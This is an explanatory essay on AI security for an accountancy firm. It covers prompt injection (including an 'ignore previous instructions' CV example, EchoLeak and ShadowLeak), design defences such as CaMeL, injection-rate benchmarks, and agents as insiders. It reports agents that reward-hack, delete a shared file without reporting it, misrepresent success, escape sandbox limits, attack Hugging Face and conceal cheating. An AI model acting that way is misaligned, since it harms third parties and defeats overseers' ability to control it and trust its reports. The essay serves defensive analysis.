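Data loss prevention software detects sensitive data leaving the organisation and blocks or logs it. For chatbots, it can run in the employee's browser or on the firm's network. It checks what the employee types or uploads for patterns, such as tax reference numbers, and for labels such as "confidential". It could catch the trainee's paste on a work computer if the accounts contain such a pattern or label. It would probably miss a paraphrase of the client's financial troubles, and it can't check what the trainee enters on a personal phone.

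It also does little about leaks that don't involve pasting. When a user creates a public link, the text is already on the supplier's servers. When the trainee asks about managers' pay, only the answer is sensitive. Memorised text passes from the supplier's model to another customer without crossing the firm's network.

A firm makes a more serious category error if it expects this software to stop an outsider who manipulates its AI. Suppose the accountancy firm installs it after the trainee's paste and marks "data leakage through AI" as dealt with. A stranger then sends the email agent a query with hidden instructions, and the agent attaches another client's tax return to its reply. No employee typed a prompt, so the software that checks employees' prompts had nothing to inspect. (EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, likewise needed only an email.)

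A filter on outgoing mail would be more likely to work, because the tax return does pass through it. But the agent is supposed to send tax documents to clients, and a return sent to the wrong client looks much like one sent to the right client. To tell them apart, the filter would need to check whose return it is and who is receiving it. If the firm has that information, it can use it earlier, by letting the agent open only the file of the client who wrote in.

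## Prompt injection: when outside text gives the orders

Letting the email agent open only one client's file would limit what a stranger could steal, but the stranger could still give the agent orders through prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

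### Why a model has no line between instructions and data

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem with a recruitment example in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software sends a language model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV itself. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives that line with the rest of the text and may act on it.

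This can happen because the model predicts each new token (a word or piece of a word) from the whole prompt, taken as one sequence that includes both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line. Developers can train a model to give more weight to their own instructions, and they can put tags around outside text to mark it as data. Both measures make it less likely that the CV will steer the model, but neither prevents it with the certainty of a file permission that keeps a trainee out of a locked folder. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research, current defences reduce the risk but offer no general solution.

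The accountancy firm has a further difficulty because most of the email it receives contains instructions. "Please send me last year's tax return" is an instruction, and the agent's job is to act on it. A filter that blocked every email containing a request would block most clients. The firm needs to know whether the sender is entitled to what they ask for, and it can't establish that from the wording of an email.

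### The comparison with SQL injection

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the firm's website has a box where clients type their name to see their invoices, and the site builds its SQL command by pasting in whatever they type. A visitor who types a name followed by a fragment of SQL can change the command so that the database returns everybody's invoices. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old and was at its worst around 2010.

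Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database has already parsed the command by the time it receives the text, so it can treat the text only as a name to look up, even if it contains SQL. David C says websites now rarely suffer from SQL injection.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that engineers beat SQL injection by changing the structure of the query, not by getting better at recognising malicious ones. The new structure leaves a blank for user input, and the database treats whatever fills it as data. A prompt has no equivalent of that blank, because English lacks the grammar that marks which parts of a SQL query are commands, and developers train models to follow instructions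 wherever they appear.

Narisetty and colleagues put prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, since in both an attacker's data ends up as a command. Ed Williams of LevelBlue similarly called prompt injection an extension of old problems with checking input. They and David C largely agree on how the technology behaves, but David C calls the comparison dangerous because of what people conclude from it. Many of David C's colleagues with a background in web security assume the two flaws are alike.

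Someone who assumes that will expect a fix, and a product that filters out injected prompts looks like one. A firm that makes this category error records prompt injection as a flaw that engineers can repair, buys the filter and marks the entry as closed. But attackers have repeatedly got past filters by adapting their wording. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and advises security teams to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains whatever they buy.

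David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The patch-installing agent that deleted firewall logs for an employee was a confused deputy. In ordinary software, engineers can usually fix this by making the program check whom it is acting for. A language model can't reliably make that check, so the firm has to expect the agent to be confused sometimes and limit the damage it can do. David C says that if the firm couldn't tolerate the remaining damage, the job may not be a good use for a language model.

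### Jailbreaking has a different adversary

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users try to persuade a model to ignore its safety limits. The espionage group that told Claude it was doing defensive tests for legitimate security firms was jailbreaking it, because the group was the user. The group's victims were other organisations.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the terms by asking who gave the instructions and what task the user had authorised. In an indirect injection, the agent follows instructions from a source with no authority, and what it does doesn't serve the user's task. In a direct injection, an authorised user's own prompt conflicts with instructions that rank higher, such as the developer's. (Other researchers draw the lines differently, and some use "prompt injection" for both.)

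A trainee who jailbreaks the firm's chat assistant can make it write something offensive, but gains no access to new files if the assistant searches with the trainee's permissions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about an assistant that manages its user's email, where the user has nothing to gain from an attack but outsiders have plenty.

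A supplier's report that its model resists jailbreaks is weak evidence about what the firm's agent will do with a hostile email. Training against jailbreaks teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware. "Attach the tax return and send it to this address" is not harmful in itself, and the agent often gets legitimate requests like it.

### What a hijacked agent can do

David C suggests estimating the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the firm's email agent, the damage would depend almost entirely on its permissions.

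| What the agent may do | The worst a hostile email could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read the email and save a draft for an accountant | A misleading draft |
| Open the file of the client who wrote in, and reply to that client's address on record | A misleading reply to the client, perhaps containing the client's own data |
| Open every client's file, and reply to whoever wrote in | Another client's tax return goes to the attacker |
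| Open every client's file, and write to any address | The same, and clients also receive fraudulent requests from the firm's real address |
| All of this, and change clients' records | The attacker's bank details also replace a client's |

The agent as the firm built it is in the fourth row. To choose a better row, the firm can use a rule that David C takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to Biba's classic integrity model, in which a program that reads untrusted data becomes less trusted itself and may no longer change anything that requires more trust.

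When a stranger writes to the accountancy firm, the rule lets the agent read what the firm publishes about its services and reply. It can't open any client's file, because the stranger couldn't. When a client writes, the agent can open that client's file. It should reply to the address the firm has on record, since a fraudster can forge an email's sender address. When an accountant asks the agent to summarise a stranger's email, the agent loses access to the client files until it has finished, even though the accountant is allowed to open all of them.

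Forwarded mail is harder to handle. Suppose a client forwards a letter from a landlord and asks whether the rent is deductible. The landlord wrote part of that email, so under a strict reading of the rule the agent should drop to the landlord's privileges and open nothing, which makes it useless for the question. The firm could pass such emails to a person, or it could relax the rule and accept that the landlord's text might steer an agent that can open only this client's file and write only to this client. That risk seems tolerable for most tax queries, because the landlord would receive nothing.

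The restriction has to be outside the model. If the firm just adds "never open another client's file" to the agent's prompt, the rule becomes part of the same text that the attacker can add to. Instead, the software that starts the agent should give it access to one folder at a time. That software also has to label each piece of text correctly by who wrote it. If an accountant pastes a stranger's email into a request, the software will probably label it as the accountant's own words, and the agent will keep all its privileges. Narisetty and colleagues consider this dependence on correct labels an under-examined weakness of such schemes.

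### EchoLeak: an injection that ends in a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this by sending the employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions, collect other data the employee could access, and cause a web request that carried the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025), named after the flaw, explains that the attack evaded Microsoft's own filter for injected prompts.

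An official advisory on the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

Both scores come with a description of EchoLeak as information disclosure, which correctly describes the loss. A firm might therefore group it with the trainee who pasted a client's accounts into a chatbot, but none of the remedies for pasting would have helped. Staff training would not have prevented it, because the employee broke no rule and the assistant was approved. Nor would a promise not to train on the data, because the data went to the attacker.

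EchoLeak belongs with the attack surface when classified by cause. It needed an outsider's text in the prompt, an assistant with access to valuable data, and a route out to the internet. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak. The firm also needs to record the loss, because that determines which clients it has to tell and what the incident costs. A register can hold both, with separate columns for cause and loss.

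Researchers found a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in a ChatGPT research tool connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the tool find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The request would have come from OpenAI's servers, so software monitoring the employee's browser and laptop might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no evidence of victims.

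### Designing the agent so that injection matters less

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees, all of which restrict what the agent can do.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do, or what the design gives up |
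|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't handle a request that its developers didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | The text can change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misjudged, and some tasks don't divide up this way |
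| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | The text can distort whatever the reading model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the outside text | The text can change the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The request can still influence the first step, such as a database search |

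*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents the dual LLM design as a separation of duties, which is the easiest way to understand it. Accountancy firms separate duties by having one person prepare a payment and another release it. In the dual LLM design, one model reads strangers' mail but can't act, and a second model acts without reading that mail.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this into a complete system. It separates control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) from untrusted data. Adapted to the firm's email agent, it would work roughly like this:

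1. A planning model receives the firm's own instruction, to answer clients' routine tax queries, and writes a short program for doing so. It never sees an email.
2. The program looks up the sender in the client list and opens that client's file.
3. A second model, with no tools, reads the email and the file and drafts an answer.
4. The software that runs the program labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. It passes those labels on to anything derived from the data, including the draft.
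5. When the program reaches the instruction to send, the software compares the labels with the recipient, and refuses if they don't match.

A hostile email can spoil the draft in step 3, but it can't add a step to the program. If it somehow got another client's return into the draft, the label would stop the message in step 5.

Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants injections in the material they read. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, and no injection of the kinds CaMeL's developers set out to stop succeeded. The agent also used about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL. Suppliers charge roughly by the token, so a firm that spent £1,000 a year on its agent might spend £2,800 with the defence.

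CaMeL's developers showed that information can still escape through side channels, where an observer learns something from what the program does. For example, if the program sends reminders only to clients who owe tax, anyone who sees that a client was sent one knows that the client owes tax, even without reading it. CaMeL also changes how an agent works, so a developer has to rewrite the agent to use it. An accountancy firm that bought its agent from a supplier can only ask the supplier to do this.

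Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think these designs would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on an email's content. But their assistant takes its orders from its owner, while the accountancy firm's agent has to work out what each sender wants, so its choice does depend on the email. The firm could have the reading model sort each query into one of ten types and return only the type. A hostile email could then be sorted into the wrong type, but the model that acts would never receive its text. The firm would have to send unusual queries to a person.

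The simplest measure is to have a person approve every message, and the firm already expects accountants to approve tax figures. An attentive accountant would notice the wrong client's return. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve things they shouldn't. They also warn that an attacker can have data encoded in invisible characters, so even an attentive accountant might miss some leaks.

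It is also unclear how well these designs would hold up against a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have mostly tested them against fixed lists of attacks, a method that made earlier defences look much stronger than they were. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which developers can add to an existing agent to check each of its actions against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and attacks written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one handwritten style of attack.

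### How often current models follow injected instructions

Suppliers now publish injection rates, which vary enormously with the test. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 has some of the most detailed figures.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | The attacks | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | Known attacks that had worked on several models, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% of attackers succeed | Not reported |
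| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Optimised against the test itself | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% of attempts |
| Browsing the web | Developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
| Writing software | Optimised against the test itself, by a stronger attacker | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% of attempts |

On the mixed tasks, run by the security company Gray Swan, 9.2% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% succeeded against most of the others. The figures for writing software are much worse, partly because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a stress test and says real attackers rarely have such advantages. The safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36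 of the 40 scenarios. A firm that looked only at the drop could easily overestimate its protection against someone who keeps trying.

When Anthropic's cyber classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the test without injection safeguards, every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the diverted requests may have contained the more dangerous injections. The classifier is meant to stop people using Claude for cyberattacks, but here it passed requests to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

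Other suppliers' figures are harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model that score in October, which implies that about one injection in 35 succeeded. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on office work, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding them.

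Even one model's attack success rate can change with the test. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September results, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and the set-up had changed, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Neither percentage measures how the accountancy firm's agent would handle the firm's mail.

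### Whether injection could become rare enough to tolerate

Some people expect training to make most of this redesign unnecessary, and their case is better than it was a year ago. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, 17.8% of single attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded. In Anthropic's September test of Fable 5.1 with a similar interface, two attempts in 2,800 succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Firms already tolerate employees who occasionally open a phishing email, so an agent that follows one hostile email in a thousand might be acceptable, especially if the alternative loses one task in twelve and costs nearly three times as much to run.

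The small number of recorded incidents seems to support this view, but it can't settle the question until more firms log what their agents read and do. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications again ranks prompt injection first, although Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that incident numbers alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks become public. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if most victims never noticed them.

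More training doesn't always make agents more resistant to prompt injection. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. Injection failures can also spread more widely than phishing failures, because copies of a model have the same weaknesses, whereas a phishing email that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions. Even OpenAI, which has reason to be optimistic, has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

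The accountancy firm can use arithmetic to help decide how much risk to tolerate. The expected yearly loss is the number of hostile emails, times the share that succeed, times the cost of each success. The firm's illustrative £20,000 a year for hijacks would fit 100 hostile emails, a one-in-a-thousand success rate and a cost of £200,000 per hijack. If attackers decide the agent is worth targeting and send 1,000 emails, the expected loss rises to £200,000. Letting the agent open only the sender's file would cut the cost of each hijack to a tenth and bring the expected loss back down to £20,000.

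Better training lowers the share of hostile emails that succeed, and cutting that share tenfold would save as much as the access limit does. But the supplier controls it, and the share can change with the next version of the model or, as with Fable 5.1, with whichever model answers. The firm also can't control how many emails attackers send, but it can decide in advance which files the agent can open.

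## AI agents as insiders: hijacked, misused or acting on their own

Many security specialists want organisations to manage AI agents as insiders, a term that normally covers employees, contractors and others with legitimate access. Schuett (2026) argues in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that traditional controls aren't enough for software that can improvise while using legitimate credentials.

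### The case for treating agents as insiders

Much of ordinary security is designed to keep outsiders out, but the accountancy firm's email agent has its own account, works inside the firm's network and opens client files as part of its job. If it sends a tax return to the wrong person, the log shows an authorised account opening a file it is allowed to open and sending a routine kind of email, so nothing in the log looks like a break-in.

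Companies have long had the same problem with people. A dishonest bookkeeper has a valid password too, so firms don't rely on the firewall to stop one. They limit what bookkeepers can open, have a second person release payments, watch for unusual activity, and cancel access on the day someone leaves. These controls could all apply to the email agent. A named manager would answer for its account and review its permissions, and the firm would close the account when it retired the agent.

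Treating AI agents as insiders also means that the insider-risk team can handle their failures. Existing definitions of a security incident may not cover harm caused by an authorised agent, but this team already deals with harm caused by people with authorised access. If the email agent sent out unapproved tax figures, the team would at least open a case.

### What Trellix's survey counted

The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 78% include AI agents and machine identities (the accounts software uses to log in) in their definition of insider risk. Respondents at 95% of the companies linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year.

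A company would count towards the second figure even if an agent played only a small part in a single minor incident. As Pogorelec points out, the figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious. Trellix sells security products, so it benefits if customers find the number frightening.

Among the 587 companies that reported an insider incident, staff and other trusted users caused 72% of incidents on average, 43% through carelessness or accidents and 29% through deliberate abuse. AI or autonomous systems caused the other 28%. However, companies may classify the same incident differently. If an employee gives an agent far too much access and the agent then deletes a client's records, one company might record this as carelessness and another as AI. The 28% may also include agents that outsiders had hijacked, which have little in common with agents that made a mistake on their own.

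More than half the respondents (52%) had no insider-risk strategy in operation, and 63% couldn't see well enough how employees used AI tools. They estimated that an insider incident goes unnoticed for about seven hours and takes another eight to deal with. If the email agent answered a query every two minutes, it would send 210 replies before anyone noticed a problem and 450 before anyone stopped it, doing as much damage as a careless trainee would do in weeks.

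### What the word "insider" merges

Insider-risk teams already distinguish between careless employees, malicious employees, and employees whose passwords an outsider has stolen. They need similar categories for AI agents, because an agent inside the organisation can cause harm for at least four reasons.

An outsider may have hijacked the agent, as when a stranger's email contains hidden instructions. This case belongs to the attack surface role, because the instructions come from outside the organisation even though the agent is inside it.

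An employee may be misusing the agent. For example, a payroll clerk who has no right to see the partners' tax files might get the agent to summarise one. The patch-installing agent that deletes firewall logs, from the six agencies' guidance, is a similar case. The threat here is an ordinary dishonest employee using an agent that has more access than they do.

The agent may simply make an error. For example, the firm has two clients called Patel, and the agent sends one of them the other's tax return. Nobody intended this, and it didn't help the agent complete its task.

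Finally, the agent may pursue its goal by means that nobody authorised. When the manager tells it to reduce unanswered queries to zero, it sends figures that no accountant has approved. This differs from an error because the action serves the goal as the manager worded it. Better models should confuse the two Patels less often, but there is no similar reason to expect them to take fewer shortcuts.

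| Control | Hijacked by an outsider | Misused by an employee | Makes an error | Uses unauthorised means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the outsider can take | Stops the clerk, if the agent can open only what the clerk can | Limits the damage | Removes some of the shortcuts |
| Screening inputs for hidden instructions | Catches some attacks | No effect, as the request is open and comes from a colleague | No effect | No effect |
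| Logs that tie each action to whoever requested it | Help to trace the hostile email | Identify the clerk, and may deter the next one | Help to find the mistake | Help to reconstruct what happened |
| Testing how the model behaves on ordinary tasks | Little effect | Little effect | Shows how often it errs | Shows how often it takes shortcuts |
| Approval by a person before anything goes out | Works if the reviewer spots the wrong recipient | Little use if the clerk is the reviewer | Catches obvious mistakes | Works if the agent can't bypass it |

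Least privilege is the only preventive control in the table that helps in every column, which is the best argument for the insider view. A firm that could afford only one measure should choose it. Before spending more, the firm would still need to know which column described its problem. Software that screens incoming email, for example, would do nothing about the clerk, the Patels or the unapproved figures.

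### Agents that meet a goal the wrong way

Unauthorised means are the least familiar of the four. A small example is the AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system. The Australian Signals Directorate classed its behaviour as specification gaming, and says ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make this more likely. The user could have given clearer instructions, and the gym could have enforced its rules on early booking.

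One gym can't show how often agents do this. In December 2026 Gray Swan, the company that ran some of the injection tests on Claude, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which is specification gaming by a system trying to earn a high score or pass a check. It puts 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheats.

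*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a file of more than nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

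The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so a buyer shouldn't read much into small differences, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. The percentages come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to see whether agents would cheat, so an agent answering routine tax queries might have fewer opportunities to cheat.

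Gray Swan's results also support treating hijacks and cheating as separate risks. On its test of indirect prompt injection, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, but they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. If the accountancy firm chose a model for its resistance to hostile emails and marked "agent risk" as done, it could end up with one that takes more shortcuts.

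Government test results are consistent with this. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI had checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time on cyber security tasks, which require the model to hack, but only within set limits. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more. In one case, AISI had mistakenly made a task impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems by running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

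The results can change with the model version and the task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have improved the model, or it may misbehave less on everyday tasks than on hacking tasks. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

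There is also some evidence from real work, in Selena Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), which examined 8,600 sessions in which people used agents to write software. About 2% of sessions included a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% included a severe case of evading monitoring. Some agents merged their changes into the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. If the email agent did something comparable in 2% of queries and handled 50 a day, the firm would average one such case a day. Software projects probably offer more shortcuts than tax queries, so the email agent's rate could be much lower.

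*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list shows that such incidents happen outside a single company's tests, but nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one.

Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment experiments of 2025 tested, in invented companies, whether models would act against the organisation they worked for. In later work on newer models, Anthropic advises caution in interpreting such experiments. Results may differ between models partly because the researchers didn't find the version of a scenario most likely to make a particular model fail. A disturbing transcript also matters less if nothing like the scenario could arise in practice, or if the model acts differently when it recognises a test.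 For an accountancy firm, an agent that sends unapproved figures to clear its queue is a more pressing concern than one that deliberately works against the firm.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents using unauthorised means. By August, OpenAI and outside investigators had each published a technical account of it.

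OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. It had relaxed some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although its public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

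Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the work. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

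Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods and disqualify them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had said in its first announcement that the models were trying to get the test solutions.

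Agents that already had the right answer also gained nothing by continuing the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found it.

Some agents described the attack as unauthorised in their reasoning and then carried on. One stopped because of this concern, but resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part. Like an email agent that obeys a stranger, the agent that resumed was following orders from a source with no authority, but here the source was another of OpenAI's agents. A filter that trusted everything from inside the company would have let the message through.

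OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams noticed activity on an earlier message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The agents later also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

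### Whose insider?

Hugging Face knew none of this when it responded. It couldn't tell which model was behind the attack, or whether someone had tricked a commercial model into helping. It repaired the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts, which would also have been the right response to a human gang.

OpenAI's remedies were almost entirely different. It isolated its test environments more strictly and began to require monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. It wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test, and it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. Hugging Face could have done none of this, because the agents weren't its own. Repairs at Hugging Face also wouldn't have prevented the agents from attacking another company.

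The two companies would therefore file the same incident under different classes. Pogorelec mentions the break-in as an example of a serious insider incident, along with one from June 2026 in which an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Both are insider incidents only for whoever was running the agents. An insider-risk team at Hugging Face would have had no agent to supervise or permissions to review.

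The accountancy firm needs to consider both attacks by other people's agents and harm done by its own. If someone else's agent attacks its website, the firm needs the same patching and monitoring as for any other attack. Its own agent might, for example, break into a supplier's system to retrieve an overdue invoice, and the firm would then have to explain what its agent had done.

Alan Woodward thinks "rogue" is the wrong word for OpenAI's agents, but Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that it fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. Hobbhahn also doubts that the agent simply did as it was told, because hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. Neither thinks the model had developed malicious goals.

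Hobbhahn's version is more useful for threat modelling, because threat modellers need to know what an agent was authorised to do. But in this case OpenAI found problems with both the model and its instructions, whereas "rogue" can suggest that only the model was at fault and "it did what it was asked" can suggest that only the instructions were. During one training run, models had received rewards after probing parts of their environment that they should have left alone. OpenAI then gave agents impossible tasks and did not monitor their reasoning during the test.

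### Where the comparison with employees fails

When a company suspects an employee, it looks for a motive, such as a grudge, a debt or an offer from a competitor. This doesn't work well for agents, because an investigator who needs a motive before taking a case seriously may never find one. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after a separate incident in British tests, researchers weren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

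The task is a better place to look. Both OpenAI's agents and the model that tried to get into AISI's systems had been struggling with tasks that had no legitimate solution. The accountancy firm's manager sets a task like that by demanding zero unanswered queries in a week when the only accountant who could approve the figures is on holiday. The manager could instead count a query as dealt with when the agent passes it to a person. This change costs nothing, but an insider-risk programme designed for people would be unlikely to include it.

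Deterrence doesn't transfer well from employees to AI agents either. An employee who sees a colleague dismissed for falsifying figures will probably hesitate to do the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something similar in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An example of failure seems to teach agents the method at least as well as it teaches them to avoid it, so the firm should remove bad examples from any shared record that its agents read.

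Rules can still help. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Training also changes behaviour through rewards and penalties, but only the supplier can do that. Suspending the email agent's account for a week would stop it from sending figures during that time but wouldn't change how it behaves afterwards.

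Vetting, by contrast, can be much more thorough for an agent than for a person. Gray Swan puts models through 25 tempting situations, several times each, and counts how often they cheat, which no employer could do with a job applicant. The accountancy firm could try a smaller version with copies of old client queries. It would also be sensible to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, because the new model may behave differently while keeping the same name and access.

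The firm would learn little from interviewing the agent, though. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models didn't reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Most of the five models tested wouldn't admit it, according to The Next Web's report on the same tests, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Testing the model alone may also mislead, because OpenAI's results changed so much with the software around the model. The firm should therefore test the whole agent, with the instructions and permissions it will have at work.

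Records of what a deployed agent did are safer evidence than its written reasoning, as long as the agent can't alter them. OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Agents had also made one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. The accountancy firm should keep the agent's logs where the agent has no write permission.

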